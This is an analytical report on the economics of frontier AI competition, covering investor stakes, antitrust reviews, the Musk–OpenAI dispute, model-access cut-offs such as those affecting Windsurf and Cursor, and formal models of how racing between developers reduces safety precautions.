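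Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including its revenue share, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). At the end of that period, OpenAI owed Microsoft $6 billion, about three months of that revenue. Microsoft doesn't disclose what it cost to provide the services, so the size of its profit is unknown.

OpenAI also said in April that it would stop transferring research to Microsoft except where Microsoft needed it to sell products. Microsoft can keep selling OpenAI's models but will learn less about how to build its own. The change makes sense for OpenAI now that Microsoft is free to compete with it at the frontier. It also suggests that investors have the most trouble keeping rights to information when those rights are most useful to them.

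### Microsoft's investment in Anthropic

Microsoft promised Anthropic up to $5 billion in late 2025 (Fortune, 2026), three weeks after the October restructuring. It had begun offering Claude in its Copilot assistant in September.

Microsoft's Anthropic shares do little to protect it if Anthropic beats OpenAI. At the $350 billion valuation reported at the time, $5 billion would buy about 1.4% of Anthropic. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI probably fell from 27% to about 23% in the March 2026 funding round. It may have kept slightly more, since Verdict lists it among the investors in that round. If a dollar of profit moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, Microsoft would lose more than 20 cents through its OpenAI stake and gain about one cent through its Anthropic stake.

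Access to Claude matters more. If Claude is better than OpenAI's models at some task, Microsoft can use it in Copilot and keep the customer. Having an alternative also strengthens Microsoft's position in negotiations with OpenAI. Microsoft could have bought access to Claude without owning shares, but the investment came with Anthropic's $30 billion order for Azure and made Microsoft one of Anthropic's main distributors.

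Microsoft bought more shares when Anthropic went public, as Clubic's *Google et Amazon vont détenir près d'un tiers d'Anthropic* reported before the listing. The amount was small, since Google, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom account for about $23.5 billion of the $26 billion private sale, leaving roughly $2.5 billion for Microsoft, Micron and TSMC together.

### How developers limit their investors

Anthropic designed its Class N shares for strategic investors. They become ordinary voting shares only when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026), so Amazon and Google can't convert their shares in order to vote them. NDTV Profit, citing the prospectus, reported that Amazon has no board seat or board observer.

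Votes would not give Amazon much power anyway, because the founders have a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote no matter how many new shares Anthropic sells. If all the non-voting shares became ordinary ones, Amazon's 14.6% stake would carry only about 7% of the vote.

The founders share power over the board with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five independent trustees with expertise in subjects such as AI safety and national security. The trust can elect and remove most of the directors, according to Financial Express. But according to the newsletter thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Either way, the suppliers don't choose the directors. OpenAI's investors don't choose its board either, because the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints it.

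The ownership caps are harder to interpret. Google's is 14.99% and Amazon's is 12%, yet Amazon owns 14.6% of the shares. The cap may use a larger share count that includes employees' and noteholders' claims. On that count, Amazon's roughly 1.92 billion shares are a little over 10% of Anthropic. The wording that Asianet Newsable quoted from the prospectus also suggests that Amazon could have waived its cap. If Amazon can do so at any time, the cap gives Anthropic little protection. Amazon may want it for its own legal or accounting reasons.

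A developer also gains independence by using several suppliers. Anthropic buys compute from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, so no single provider can stop all its work, and each sees only part of its operations. But Anthropic has to make its software run on different chips, and it could perhaps get a bigger discount by giving one supplier all its business. The arrangement is also less reassuring because three of the four suppliers own shares in Anthropic and all four sell competing models.

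### When a minority stake counts as a merger

Merger law often covers minority stakes, but the rules differ by country. US law can apply to the purchase of any part of a company if the purchase may substantially reduce competition, with an exception for shares bought solely as an investment. Buyers generally don't have to notify the US agencies before acquiring non-voting shares, so these purchases are easier to complete, but they can still be challenged. In the European Union, the test is whether the investor has gained decisive influence over the company.

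The UK uses a lower standard, called material influence. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can find that an investor has material influence if it can affect a company's policy without controlling the company. The CMA may examine a holding of 15% or more, and sometimes a smaller one if the investor has other sources of influence, such as a board seat or a supply contract. Google's 14.99% cap is just below that level, though Google hasn't publicly said that this is the reason. The CMA can review a deal only if it also meets a size test.

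The CMA looked at five AI partnerships in 2024 and 2025:

| Partnership | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and the French developer Mistral | May 2024 | Not a merger, because Microsoft had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | A merger, but no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Outside the CMA's powers, because Anthropic's UK business was too small |
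| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Not a merger, because Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Not a new merger, because Microsoft's influence had not become control |

Microsoft's deal with Inflection was the only one the CMA treated as a merger. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and licensed its technology without buying the company, and the CMA decided that this amounted to taking over part of a business. Microsoft's billions in OpenAI did not count as a new merger because the CMA thought Microsoft had already gained material influence in 2019. For a new merger, Microsoft would have had to take control of OpenAI's commercial policy. That was harder to argue by early 2025 because OpenAI was becoming less dependent on Microsoft for compute.

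In four of the five cases, the CMA therefore never decided whether the partnership harmed competition. The Amazon decision in particular is a poor guide to the position in late 2026, because Anthropic is now much larger and a new transaction might well pass the size test.

In August 2024 the US Justice Department won a case against Google for illegally maintaining a monopoly in search. That November it asked the court to make Google sell its investments in AI companies, including Anthropic. The department argued that chatbots might come to compete with search and that Google could use its stakes to weaken them.

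Anthropic objected that a forced sale would reduce its value and make it harder to raise money. The size of the stake supports the objection. Google owned about 14% of Anthropic, which was valued at $61.5 billion in March 2025. Google would therefore have had to sell about $8.6 billion of shares, more than twice the $3.5 billion that Anthropic raised that month. Investors who could buy cheaply from Google would have had less reason to invest in Anthropic directly.

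The Justice Department dropped the demand in March 2025. It said evidence from AI companies showed a risk of unintended consequences, and it asked instead for notice of Google's future AI investments. Judge Amit Mehta did not order a sale when he ruled on remedies that September. The reversal makes sense if the aim was to create stronger rivals to Google Search, because taking money away from one of them could have weakened it.

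### The FTC's three concerns

FTC staff did not conclude that any of the partnerships broke the law. They identified three areas to watch.

They worried that other developers might find it harder to get compute and skilled staff. A cloud provider might favour a developer it owned shares in, or have few chips left after serving it. One provider complained internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate amount of its scarce chips. Another document, from 2023, described start-ups that needed chips for short periods and couldn't get them.

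The staff also thought developers might struggle to leave their providers because of spending commitments and the work of rewriting software. By late 2026 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic depended on one provider, so this concern looks overstated. But the commitments have grown. Anthropic reportedly promised in 2023 to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years, and it now owes Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036.

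Their remaining concern was that providers could use confidential information to build competing products. This concern has the most direct support in the documents, since one provider planned to train on its partner's output. It is also the hardest to check from outside, because a model that improves after its maker sees a partner's research might have improved anyway.

Andrew Ferguson, then one of the FTC's five commissioners, voted to publish the factual findings but objected to the section on these concerns. His *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry. The staff had written that the effect on competition was beyond the study's scope. He told readers to skip the section or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". Melissa Holyoak joined him, and her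 *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025) suggested that future work examine whether contracts between these companies restrict free speech.

Ferguson was right about the limits of the evidence. The FTC collected documents only from the partners, so it could show that there was a chip shortage, but not how many start-ups failed because of it or whether start-ups would have got more chips without the partnerships. His argument is weaker against the concern about information, which is based on rights in the contracts and the companies' own plans.

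Ferguson also thought the partnerships could be harmful, and wrote that the FTC had to stop large technology companies from blunting competition by controlling AI innovators. Later events supported his preference for waiting in one respect, because Microsoft lost its exclusivity without any agency ordering it. But OpenAI needed almost seven years and Microsoft's consent to end that exclusivity, and a smaller developer with less to offer might not have succeeded.

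Ferguson became chairman of the FTC three days after publishing his dissent. The agency had opened a broad investigation of Microsoft in late 2024, covering its cloud and AI businesses, and was reportedly still gathering evidence in early 2026. In October 2025, ChatGPT subscribers also sued Microsoft, claiming that its exclusive contract had limited OpenAI's compute and raised their subscription prices. The April 2026 amendment ended the remaining exclusivity, but it would not settle a claim for past overcharges. The status of both matters in late 2026 is unclear. Competition agencies often investigate for years without announcing it, so they could be investigating Google's or Amazon's stake in Anthropic even if there is no public case.

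## Why firms refuse to fund rivals or cut them off

Microsoft's exclusive rights limited where OpenAI could buy compute and sell its models, but Microsoft was also paying for OpenAI to grow. A company that wants a rival to grow more slowly can refuse to invest in it, but then it gives up a stake that might have become valuable. It can ask other investors not to fund the rival, though they may want cheaper shares in return for that promise. It can also stop selling the rival something it needs, but it loses those sales.

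### Raising a rival's costs

A company can gain from these tactics even if the rival stays in business, as Steven Salop and David Scheffman argued in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A firm that sells below cost to bankrupt a competitor loses money immediately and can only hope to earn it back later. If it instead makes the competitor's inputs more expensive, the competitor immediately produces less and the market price rises. The firm gains as long as the price rises by more than its own average cost does.

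The two-firm market from the discussion of shareholdings shows roughly how large this gain could be. With no production costs and no shareholding, each firm produces 0.333 and makes a profit of 0.111. If one firm raises the other's cost by 0.10 per unit, the rival cuts its output to 0.267, the first firm expands to 0.367, and the price rises by a tenth. The first firm's profit rises to 0.134 and the rival's falls to 0.071. The first firm would still gain if the tactic also raised its own costs, provided they rose by less than half as much as the rival's.

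A firm gains less from raising a rival's costs when other competitors benefit too. With a third firm in the market, it gains 0.013 instead of 0.023, and the third firm also gains 0.013 without doing anything. If OpenAI made compute more expensive for Anthropic, for example, Google could pick up many of the customers Anthropic lost.

Withholding money hurts a rival less directly than withholding chips. A developer that pays more for capital spends no more to answer each customer's request, so it has no immediate reason to raise its prices. It suffers later, if it can't afford the research or data centres for its next model.

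### Elon Musk and OpenAI

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI to compete with Google, stopped supporting it after a dispute over control, and later started a competitor. Google had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. In July 2015, Musk, Sam Altman and others met for dinner to discuss whether a new laboratory could keep up with it, according to the counterclaims that OpenAI (2025) filed after Musk sued. The filing is one side's case, but it quotes many of Musk's own messages. In February 2016, Musk emailed Altman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", as quoted in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

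OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Musk's cofounders had planned to announce $100 million in funding, but he told them to say $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. By 2017, OpenAI's Dota 2 experiments had convinced the founders that progress depended on compute and would cost billions of dollars a year. They agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company that could take investment.

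Musk and OpenAI's other founders could not agree on who would run the company. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted to be chief executive, own most of the shares and control the board, at least at first. He told two of the founders that he needed the largest share because a colony on Mars would cost $80 billion. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, objected that this structure would let Musk become a dictator over AGI if he chose to. Altman later testified that when the founders asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died, Musk said he might pass it to his children, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

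Musk then proposed that Tesla absorb OpenAI, which he thought was otherwise certain to fail against Google. The others refused, and he left the board in February 2018. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that he testified to giving $38 million, while the 2025 court order put his donations at more than $44 million. By either figure, he gave less than 5% of the $1 billion. He continued some support after 2018. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* reports that he last contributed four years before his 2024 lawsuit.

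Musk and OpenAI explain their break differently. In September 2017, Musk wrote in an email that he would no longer fund OpenAI until the others made a firm commitment to stay. His lawyers offered the email as evidence that he donated on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit. OpenAI says it shows he was angry about not getting control. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers noted evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself. That weakens his explanation, although he may still have felt misled.

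Musk's decision to stop donating made sense even if he expected someone else to replace his money. A donor gets no shares, so sV in the earlier inequality is zero and the donor receives only O, which for Musk was influence over OpenAI. Once the other founders had refused him control, he had little to gain by donating more.

OpenAI kept going after Musk withheld his money. It announced a for-profit subsidiary in March 2019 and raised $1 billion from Microsoft that year, as much as Musk had originally promised. His departure probably affected what kind of company OpenAI became, since it now needed a partner with computers and a commercial interest. Leaving may also have cost Musk more than it cost OpenAI. OpenAI says that it offered him equity in the subsidiary and that he declined. At the November 2026 valuation, each 1% of OpenAI is worth about $12.5 billion.

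Musk founded xAI in 2023 and sued OpenAI in August 2024, arguing that it had betrayed the charitable purpose of his donations. In February 2025 he led a group that offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets. The next month, Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. She thought it was a toss-up whether his donations had created a charitable trust, and said his bid undermined his claim of irreparable harm.

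On 18 May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. After three weeks of testimony, it deliberated for about two hours and did not rule on the merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal (The Decoder, 2026). xAI has appealed in a separate case, which accuses OpenAI of stealing data-centre secrets by hiring xAI staff. The lower court dismissed that case twice (International Business Times, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*).

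OpenAI's lawyers argued throughout the trial that Musk was suing to slow down a competitor, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. The lawsuit fits Salop and Scheffman's theory in some respects. An order blocking the restructuring would have made it harder for OpenAI to raise money and cost Musk little more than his legal fees. But a competitor can also have a genuine grievance. The judge took Musk's seriously enough to offer a faster trial, and the verdict did not settle whether it had merit. If the aim was to keep money from OpenAI, the lawsuit failed, because OpenAI restructured in October 2025 and had raised another $122 billion by the following March.

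### OpenAI's request to investors

xAI joined Musk's lawsuit as a plaintiff, partly because of something OpenAI had asked of its own investors. In October 2024, OpenAI was raising $6.6 billion and wanted the investors to stay away from five other companies. Hu, Tong and Cai (2024), in *OpenAI asks investors to avoid five AI startups including Sutskever's SSI*, named them as Anthropic, xAI, Sutskever's new company Safe Superintelligence, and two makers of AI search tools, Perplexity and Glean. Venture investors often avoid direct competitors of companies they already own, but it was unusual for a company to give them a list. The request was not legally binding and did not apply to investments they had already made.

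The Financial Times gave a stronger account, in which three people who knew about the negotiations said OpenAI had made clear that it expected an exclusive arrangement, according to the extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI Asks Investors Not To Back Rival Startups*.

When xAI asked the court to ban what it called a "fund no competitors" edict, Altman denied under oath that OpenAI had made anyone's investment conditional on avoiding its rivals. He said OpenAI had told investors who would receive ongoing access to confidential information that it would end that access if they made non-passive investments in a competitor. OpenAI argued that an investor closely involved with two competitors could misuse what it learned from one. FTC staff had a similar worry about cloud providers.

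The judge rejected xAI's request, mainly for lack of evidence. xAI relied on news articles, and no investor confirmed its account. Its finance chief said that one venture investor had refused to invest in xAI because of OpenAI's rule, but he said this too late for the judge to consider it. For the court to treat the rule as automatically illegal, xAI also had to show an agreement between competitors, such as a pact among the investors. xAI had raised more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's own investors, so it was hard to argue that the rule had done irreparable harm.

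The judge did not decide whether Altman's account was true. His account is compatible with much of the reporting, because an investor could easily hear a warning about losing information as a request to stay away from rivals. It is harder to reconcile with the Financial Times' description of an exclusive arrangement.

Why would an investor agree to such a limit? Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton answered a similar question about customers in *Contracts as a Barrier to Entry* (1987). In their main example, with the numbers multiplied by 100, a customer values a product at 100 and an established supplier can make it for 50. A potential newcomer's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Without a contract, the newcomer enters if its cost is below 50, and competition pushes the price down from 100 to 50. The customer therefore has an even chance of saving 50, worth 25 on average.

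The supplier can instead offer a contract with a price of 75 and a penalty of 50 for leaving. The customer is no worse off, since it now gains 25 for certain. But the newcomer has to charge 25 or less to make up for the penalty, so it enters only a quarter of the time. The supplier's profit rises from 25 to 31.25 on average, because it keeps the customer more often and collects the penalty when the customer leaves. The newcomer earns less, and the contract sometimes keeps it out even though it could make the product more cheaply than the supplier.

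On Altman's account, an OpenAI investor is in the position of that customer, and the penalty is losing access to OpenAI's confidential information. If that information is worth $20 million to an investor considering putting $500 million into Anthropic, Anthropic could offset the penalty with a 4% discount on the shares. That discount is small compared with the growth in Anthropic's valuation, which rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $350 billion by that November. An investor that expected anything like this growth would have given up the information and bought the shares at full price.

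Aghion and Bolton also found that a supplier can get more out of such contracts when it has many customers, because each one that signs makes a newcomer less likely to enter and lower prices for the rest. OpenAI would similarly have needed most of the large investors to comply, and they did not. Microsoft and Nvidia took part in the 2024 round and announced investments in Anthropic 13 months later. The venture fund Altimeter was also in that round and bought Anthropic shares in 2026. Amazon invested in Anthropic first and in OpenAI later.

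Many investors were already backing several developers before OpenAI made its request. Fidelity, for example, owned shares in both OpenAI and xAI. In *More VC Firms Are Investing in AI Rivals*, Mascarenhas compared this to buying an index fund. In *Will OpenAI’s Investor Terms Hurt Anthropic—or Help It?*, Clark expected investors not aligned with OpenAI to keep backing several developers, because doing so protects them against picking the wrong company. The rule as Altman described it might not have stopped them, since it applied only to non-passive investments and much of Anthropic's stock is non-voting.

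A company also needs to be in demand among investors to make this kind of request. OpenAI could ask for loyalty in 2024, when many wanted its shares. In the autumn of 2026, when its funding round fell short of the first target, it could hardly turn away an investor for also owning part of Anthropic.

### When cutting off a customer pays

A company that stops selling to a rival gives up the profit on those sales. It gains if enough of the rival's customers then buy from it directly. Economists call this tactic foreclosure, and the basic test is that it pays when

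dR > W

W is the profit the company made by selling to the rival. R is the profit it would make if all the affected customers switched to its own product, and d is the share of those customers who switch.

Suppose a developer sells $100 million of model access a year to a coding app, and answering the app's requests costs it $50 million. The developer also has its own coding tool, where the same amount of use would bring in $140 million. Its profit from supplying the app (W) is then $50 million, and its profit from serving all that use through its own tool (R) would be $90 million. About 56% of the affected customers would have to switch to the developer's tool before it gained from cutting the app off.

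| Case | Profit given up (W) | Profit if everyone switches (R) | Share that must switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $50m | $90m | 56% |
| The app pays $120m for the same access | $70m | $90m | 78% |
| The developer's own tool brings in only $110m | $50m | $60m | 83% |
| Compute is scarce, so the developer can resell 80% of any capacity left unused | $10m if nobody switches | $90m | 20% |

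The last row shows why a shortage of compute makes foreclosure more attractive. If other customers are waiting for the capacity, the developer gives up little by refusing to sell it to a rival.

This test leaves out the damage to the developer's reputation. Other app companies may worry that they could be cut off next and move some of their business elsewhere. The most the developer can gain in the starting example is $40 million a year. If it also sells $10 billion of access a year to other companies at the same 50% margin, losing just 1% of those sales would cost it $50 million a year in profit. But the test also leaves out any gains in later years from having a weaker rival.

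A developer can also hold back part of its support without ending the contract. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a developer that sets its fee and decides how much information and how many tools to share with an app company, knowing that a competing model will arrive later. Sharing more makes the developer's model cheaper to use but also makes it easier for the app company to switch to the competitor. The app company also learns from experience how to get the best out of the model it already has.

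The developer's best choice depends on how much that experience is worth. If it is worth little, the developer shares everything and charges a high fee until the app company leaves. If it is worth more, the developer keeps the high fee but shares less, so that leaving is harder. If it is worth a great deal, the developer lowers its fee and shares somewhat more than in the middle case, because experience is then much of what keeps the app company from leaving. A rule that forced developers to share everything could backfire, because a developer that could no longer keep the customer would have no reason to offer the low fee.

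### Anthropic's cut-offs in 2025

In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude while the press was reporting that OpenAI would buy the start-up for about $3 billion. Windsurf made a coding tool that offered several companies' models. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told TechCrunch that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said that Anthropic was short of compute and wanted to save it for customers it expected to keep.

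Windsurf complained that it had received less than five days' notice and had been willing to pay for the full capacity. It also competed with Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Code, but Anthropic seems to have objected to OpenAI and not to competition from Windsurf as such. After OpenAI's purchase fell through in July, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and another start-up, Cognition, bought what was left of the company. Windsurf then got Claude back, even though Cognition makes coding tools too.

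Kaplan's remark about compute matches the last row of the table. If Anthropic could sell the same capacity to someone else, it would have lost little revenue by dropping Windsurf, even if few of Windsurf's users moved to Claude Code. OpenAI's plan to buy Windsurf also made Windsurf a less valuable customer, because OpenAI would probably have moved the users to its own models eventually.

In August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said that OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude's coding tools before GPT-5 launched, and that this broke its terms of service. Those terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products or train competing models. OpenAI replied that developers routinely test one another's models to measure progress and improve safety, and that Anthropic still had access to OpenAI's models.

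Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. That exception is sensible but hard to enforce, because a competitor can use a test that exposes a dangerous flaw to learn which tasks Claude does better. The cut-off probably did not slow OpenAI much, since OpenAI had its own coding models. At most, it limited what OpenAI could learn from Claude, and Anthropic lost only one customer's spending.

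### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor, a coding tool made by the start-up Anysphere, also offered its users a choice of models. SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to buy Anysphere for $60 billion in stock and completed the purchase in August, according to Shah and Kalia. SpaceX wanted a coding agent that could compete with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and its AI business had already been training a model with Cursor, as Fortune (2026) reported.

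On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor and proposed 12 November as the end date. It also said that Cursor would not get future models such as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) said the company could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service. OpenAI claimed that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI also said it now had more responsibility for how customers use its most capable models.

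Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, responded that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He also said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Musk wrote that he "couldn't care less".

IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) gives a more commercial explanation, arguing that OpenAI had turned access to its models into a competitive weapon and strengthened Codex. The timing fits both explanations, because the purchase gave OpenAI a partner it distrusted and also made Cursor part of a company that trains frontier models. But OpenAI had supplied Cursor for nearly four years, even after Codex became a competitor, so competition between the two coding tools was not enough on its own to make OpenAI stop.

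OpenAI also had reason to decide quickly, because the contract allowed it to cancel only for a limited time after a change of ownership. If OpenAI had waited to see how SpaceX behaved, it might have lost that right and had to supply one of its main competitors on terms it had agreed with a start-up.

OpenAI probably had little revenue to lose. If Cursor spent a hypothetical $4 billion a year on models and OpenAI received 5% of it, the contract would be worth $200 million, or 0.5% of OpenAI's annualized third-quarter revenue. SpaceX might also have ended these sales by steering Cursor's users towards Grok. In Xu and colleagues' economic model, an app company that merges with a developer uses only that developer's AI model, even if a competing one would be cheaper to adapt.

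The cut-off was also incomplete. Developers could still connect their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor or install OpenAI's Codex extension in it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November*. A personal account wouldn't work with some features, including autocomplete and background agents. OpenAI keeps the revenue from developers who use these workarounds but doesn't draw them away from Cursor, so it loses less and could gain less than it would from a complete cut-off.

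Anthropic said it would increase the compute behind Claude in Cursor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. This looks inconsistent with its treatment of Windsurf the year before, since Cursor now belongs to a company with a competing model. But Anthropic rents a large part of its compute from SpaceX under a contract that SpaceX can end on 90 days' notice, so refusing to supply SpaceX would be much riskier than refusing OpenAI was. Anthropic could also expect to win some of that 5% of traffic as OpenAI leaves.

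### When withholding works

Withholding support is most likely to hold a rival back when few others can supply the same thing, the rival can't do without it, and the supplier loses little revenue. A leading developer can usually find other investors. OpenAI could replace Musk's money, and its rivals could replace money from any investor that heeded OpenAI's 2024 request not to fund them. Cutting off access to a model is not much more effective against an app like Cursor, which already offers its users several others.

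Cutting off a rival's compute could do serious harm, especially during a shortage. If SpaceX ended its contract with Anthropic, Anthropic would have three months to replace capacity that costs about $3.1 billion a month, and other suppliers might have none available. The shortage would also help SpaceX find new customers for the chips, but few companies could take over a contract that large. OpenAI might want the capacity, but it was already making heavy losses. SpaceX would probably have to split the chips among many smaller customers, use some of them for Grok, or accept a lower price.

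A small developer has much less protection. If it rents 1% of a provider's chips, the provider can find another tenant within days when compute is scarce, but the developer may find no other supplier. Small developers are also less likely to have several cloud contracts or investors with their own data centres. An established company could therefore do more harm by withholding compute from a promising newcomer than from Anthropic or OpenAI, and would lose little revenue by doing so.

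## How a race reduces care: the formal models

A developer can get ahead of its rivals by denying them money or compute, or by spending less time making sure its own models are safe. Researchers have been modelling the trade-off between speed and safety mathematically since at least 2013. In most of their models, competing developers take less care than they would if they could decide together, but in one, competition can also make them wait.

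### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ. Each team also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

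A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams, and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. They all choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team then lowers its safety by 0.01, it gains something and loses something:

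- Its chance of winning rises by 0.01/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is 0.01 × se/μ.
- Its own AI becomes more likely to cause a disaster, by 0.01. This matters only if the team would have won anyway, so the expected loss is 0.01/n.

Teams cut safety until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, at s = μ/(en). This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its choice alone. If μ is at least en, no team cuts safety.

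When two rival teams have full enmity (e = 1) and skill has a weight (μ) of 1 relative to cutting corners, each team chooses a safety level (s) of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%. If the two teams halved their enmity, both would choose complete safety. A larger μ also reduces the risk, because cutting corners then gives a team less of an advantage relative to skill.

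The result depends on what the teams know about one another's progress. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the biggest risks, because they can't win otherwise. If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap between the top two teams, Δ, matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff from overtaking. If it stays behind, it expects s(1 − e). The runner-up does better by overtaking whenever s is above Δ/e, so the leader has to keep s at or below that level to stay ahead. When the lead is very small, this leaves almost no room for precautions.

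The model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Case | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely, but it can make one less likely when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With an e of 0.5 and a μ of 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because the best of five teams is rarely so weak that it needs to cut corners.

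The warning about shared knowledge depends on the assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) also let luck affect who wins. Cutting corners then improves a team's chance of winning by less, and teams that learn they are far apart compete less. Only teams that learn they are close become more reckless. Emery, Park and Trager found that when a small lead was not decisive, races were often safer if every team knew all the teams' capabilities than if each knew only its own.

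They also dropped the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. The race became more dangerous the more the losers' precautions mattered, partly because losers tend to be the weaker teams and partly because each team relied on the others to be careful. This version seems closer to frontier AI, where a developer in second or third place still runs a powerful model.

### The price of a month's delay

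*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a preprint from November, models a race that lasts months or years. The race covers a "takeoff period" that starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable, and a larger share gets it to the end sooner.

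The hazard is the monthly rate of catastrophic failure or loss of control, given that neither has happened yet. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). A cumulative hazard of 0.12 means a probability of about 11%, and one of 1.39 means 75%.

Going slower gives safety researchers longer to learn before each new level of capability, but developers also spend more months running models that are already dangerous. With Gan's numbers, a year of safety research cuts all later hazard by almost two thirds, and the extra learning outweighs the extra exposure.

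A catastrophe at any developer destroys every developer's stake. If no catastrophe occurs, each developer keeps a valuable business and one also wins a prize, which represents commercial leadership. Arriving early raises a developer's chance of winning the prize. A developer that arrives a year before two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance, compared with one in three if all three arrive together.

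Suppose three developers each have a stake worth $100 billion, half of which comes from the chance of winning the prize. One of them considers arriving a month later, which would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.01. With Gan's values for the other numbers, the delay has these effects, in billions of dollars:

| Effect of the delay | Developer that slows down | Each of its two rivals | All three together |
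|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe is less likely | +1.00 | +1.00 | +3.00 |
| Its income arrives later | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| The odds of winning the prize change | −2.50 | +1.25 | 0 |
| Total | −1.75 | +2.25 | +2.75 |

The developer won't slow down, because it would lose $1.75 billion, even though the three developers together would gain $2.75 billion. It ignores the $2 billion its rivals would gain from the lower risk. The risk that one developer's speed imposes on others is called the hazard externality. The developer also wants to keep the $2.5 billion that would pass to its rivals if it slowed down. Economists call this kind of gain business stealing, because it comes at a rival's expense and creates nothing new.

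For the general rule, let V be the amount by which the cumulative hazard would fall if all N developers arrived a month later. One developer's delay achieves only V/N. It costs that developer r, the monthly discount rate, because its income arrives later. It also costs k(N − 1)p/N in lost odds of the prize, where k is the reward to being early and p is the prize's share of the industry's value. The developer therefore accepts the delay only if

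V ≥ Nr + k(N − 1)p

Gan assumes three developers, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, k = 7.5% and p = 0.5. The right-hand side is then 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25% a month.

A common rule, meaning a limit that binds every developer at once, would delay them all equally. Nobody's odds of winning the prize would change, and each developer would get the full benefit V while losing only r. They would accept any month of delay that lowered the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25%. In the example, a month's delay by all three would lower it by 3%, so under a common rule they would accept a delay that they reject when racing.

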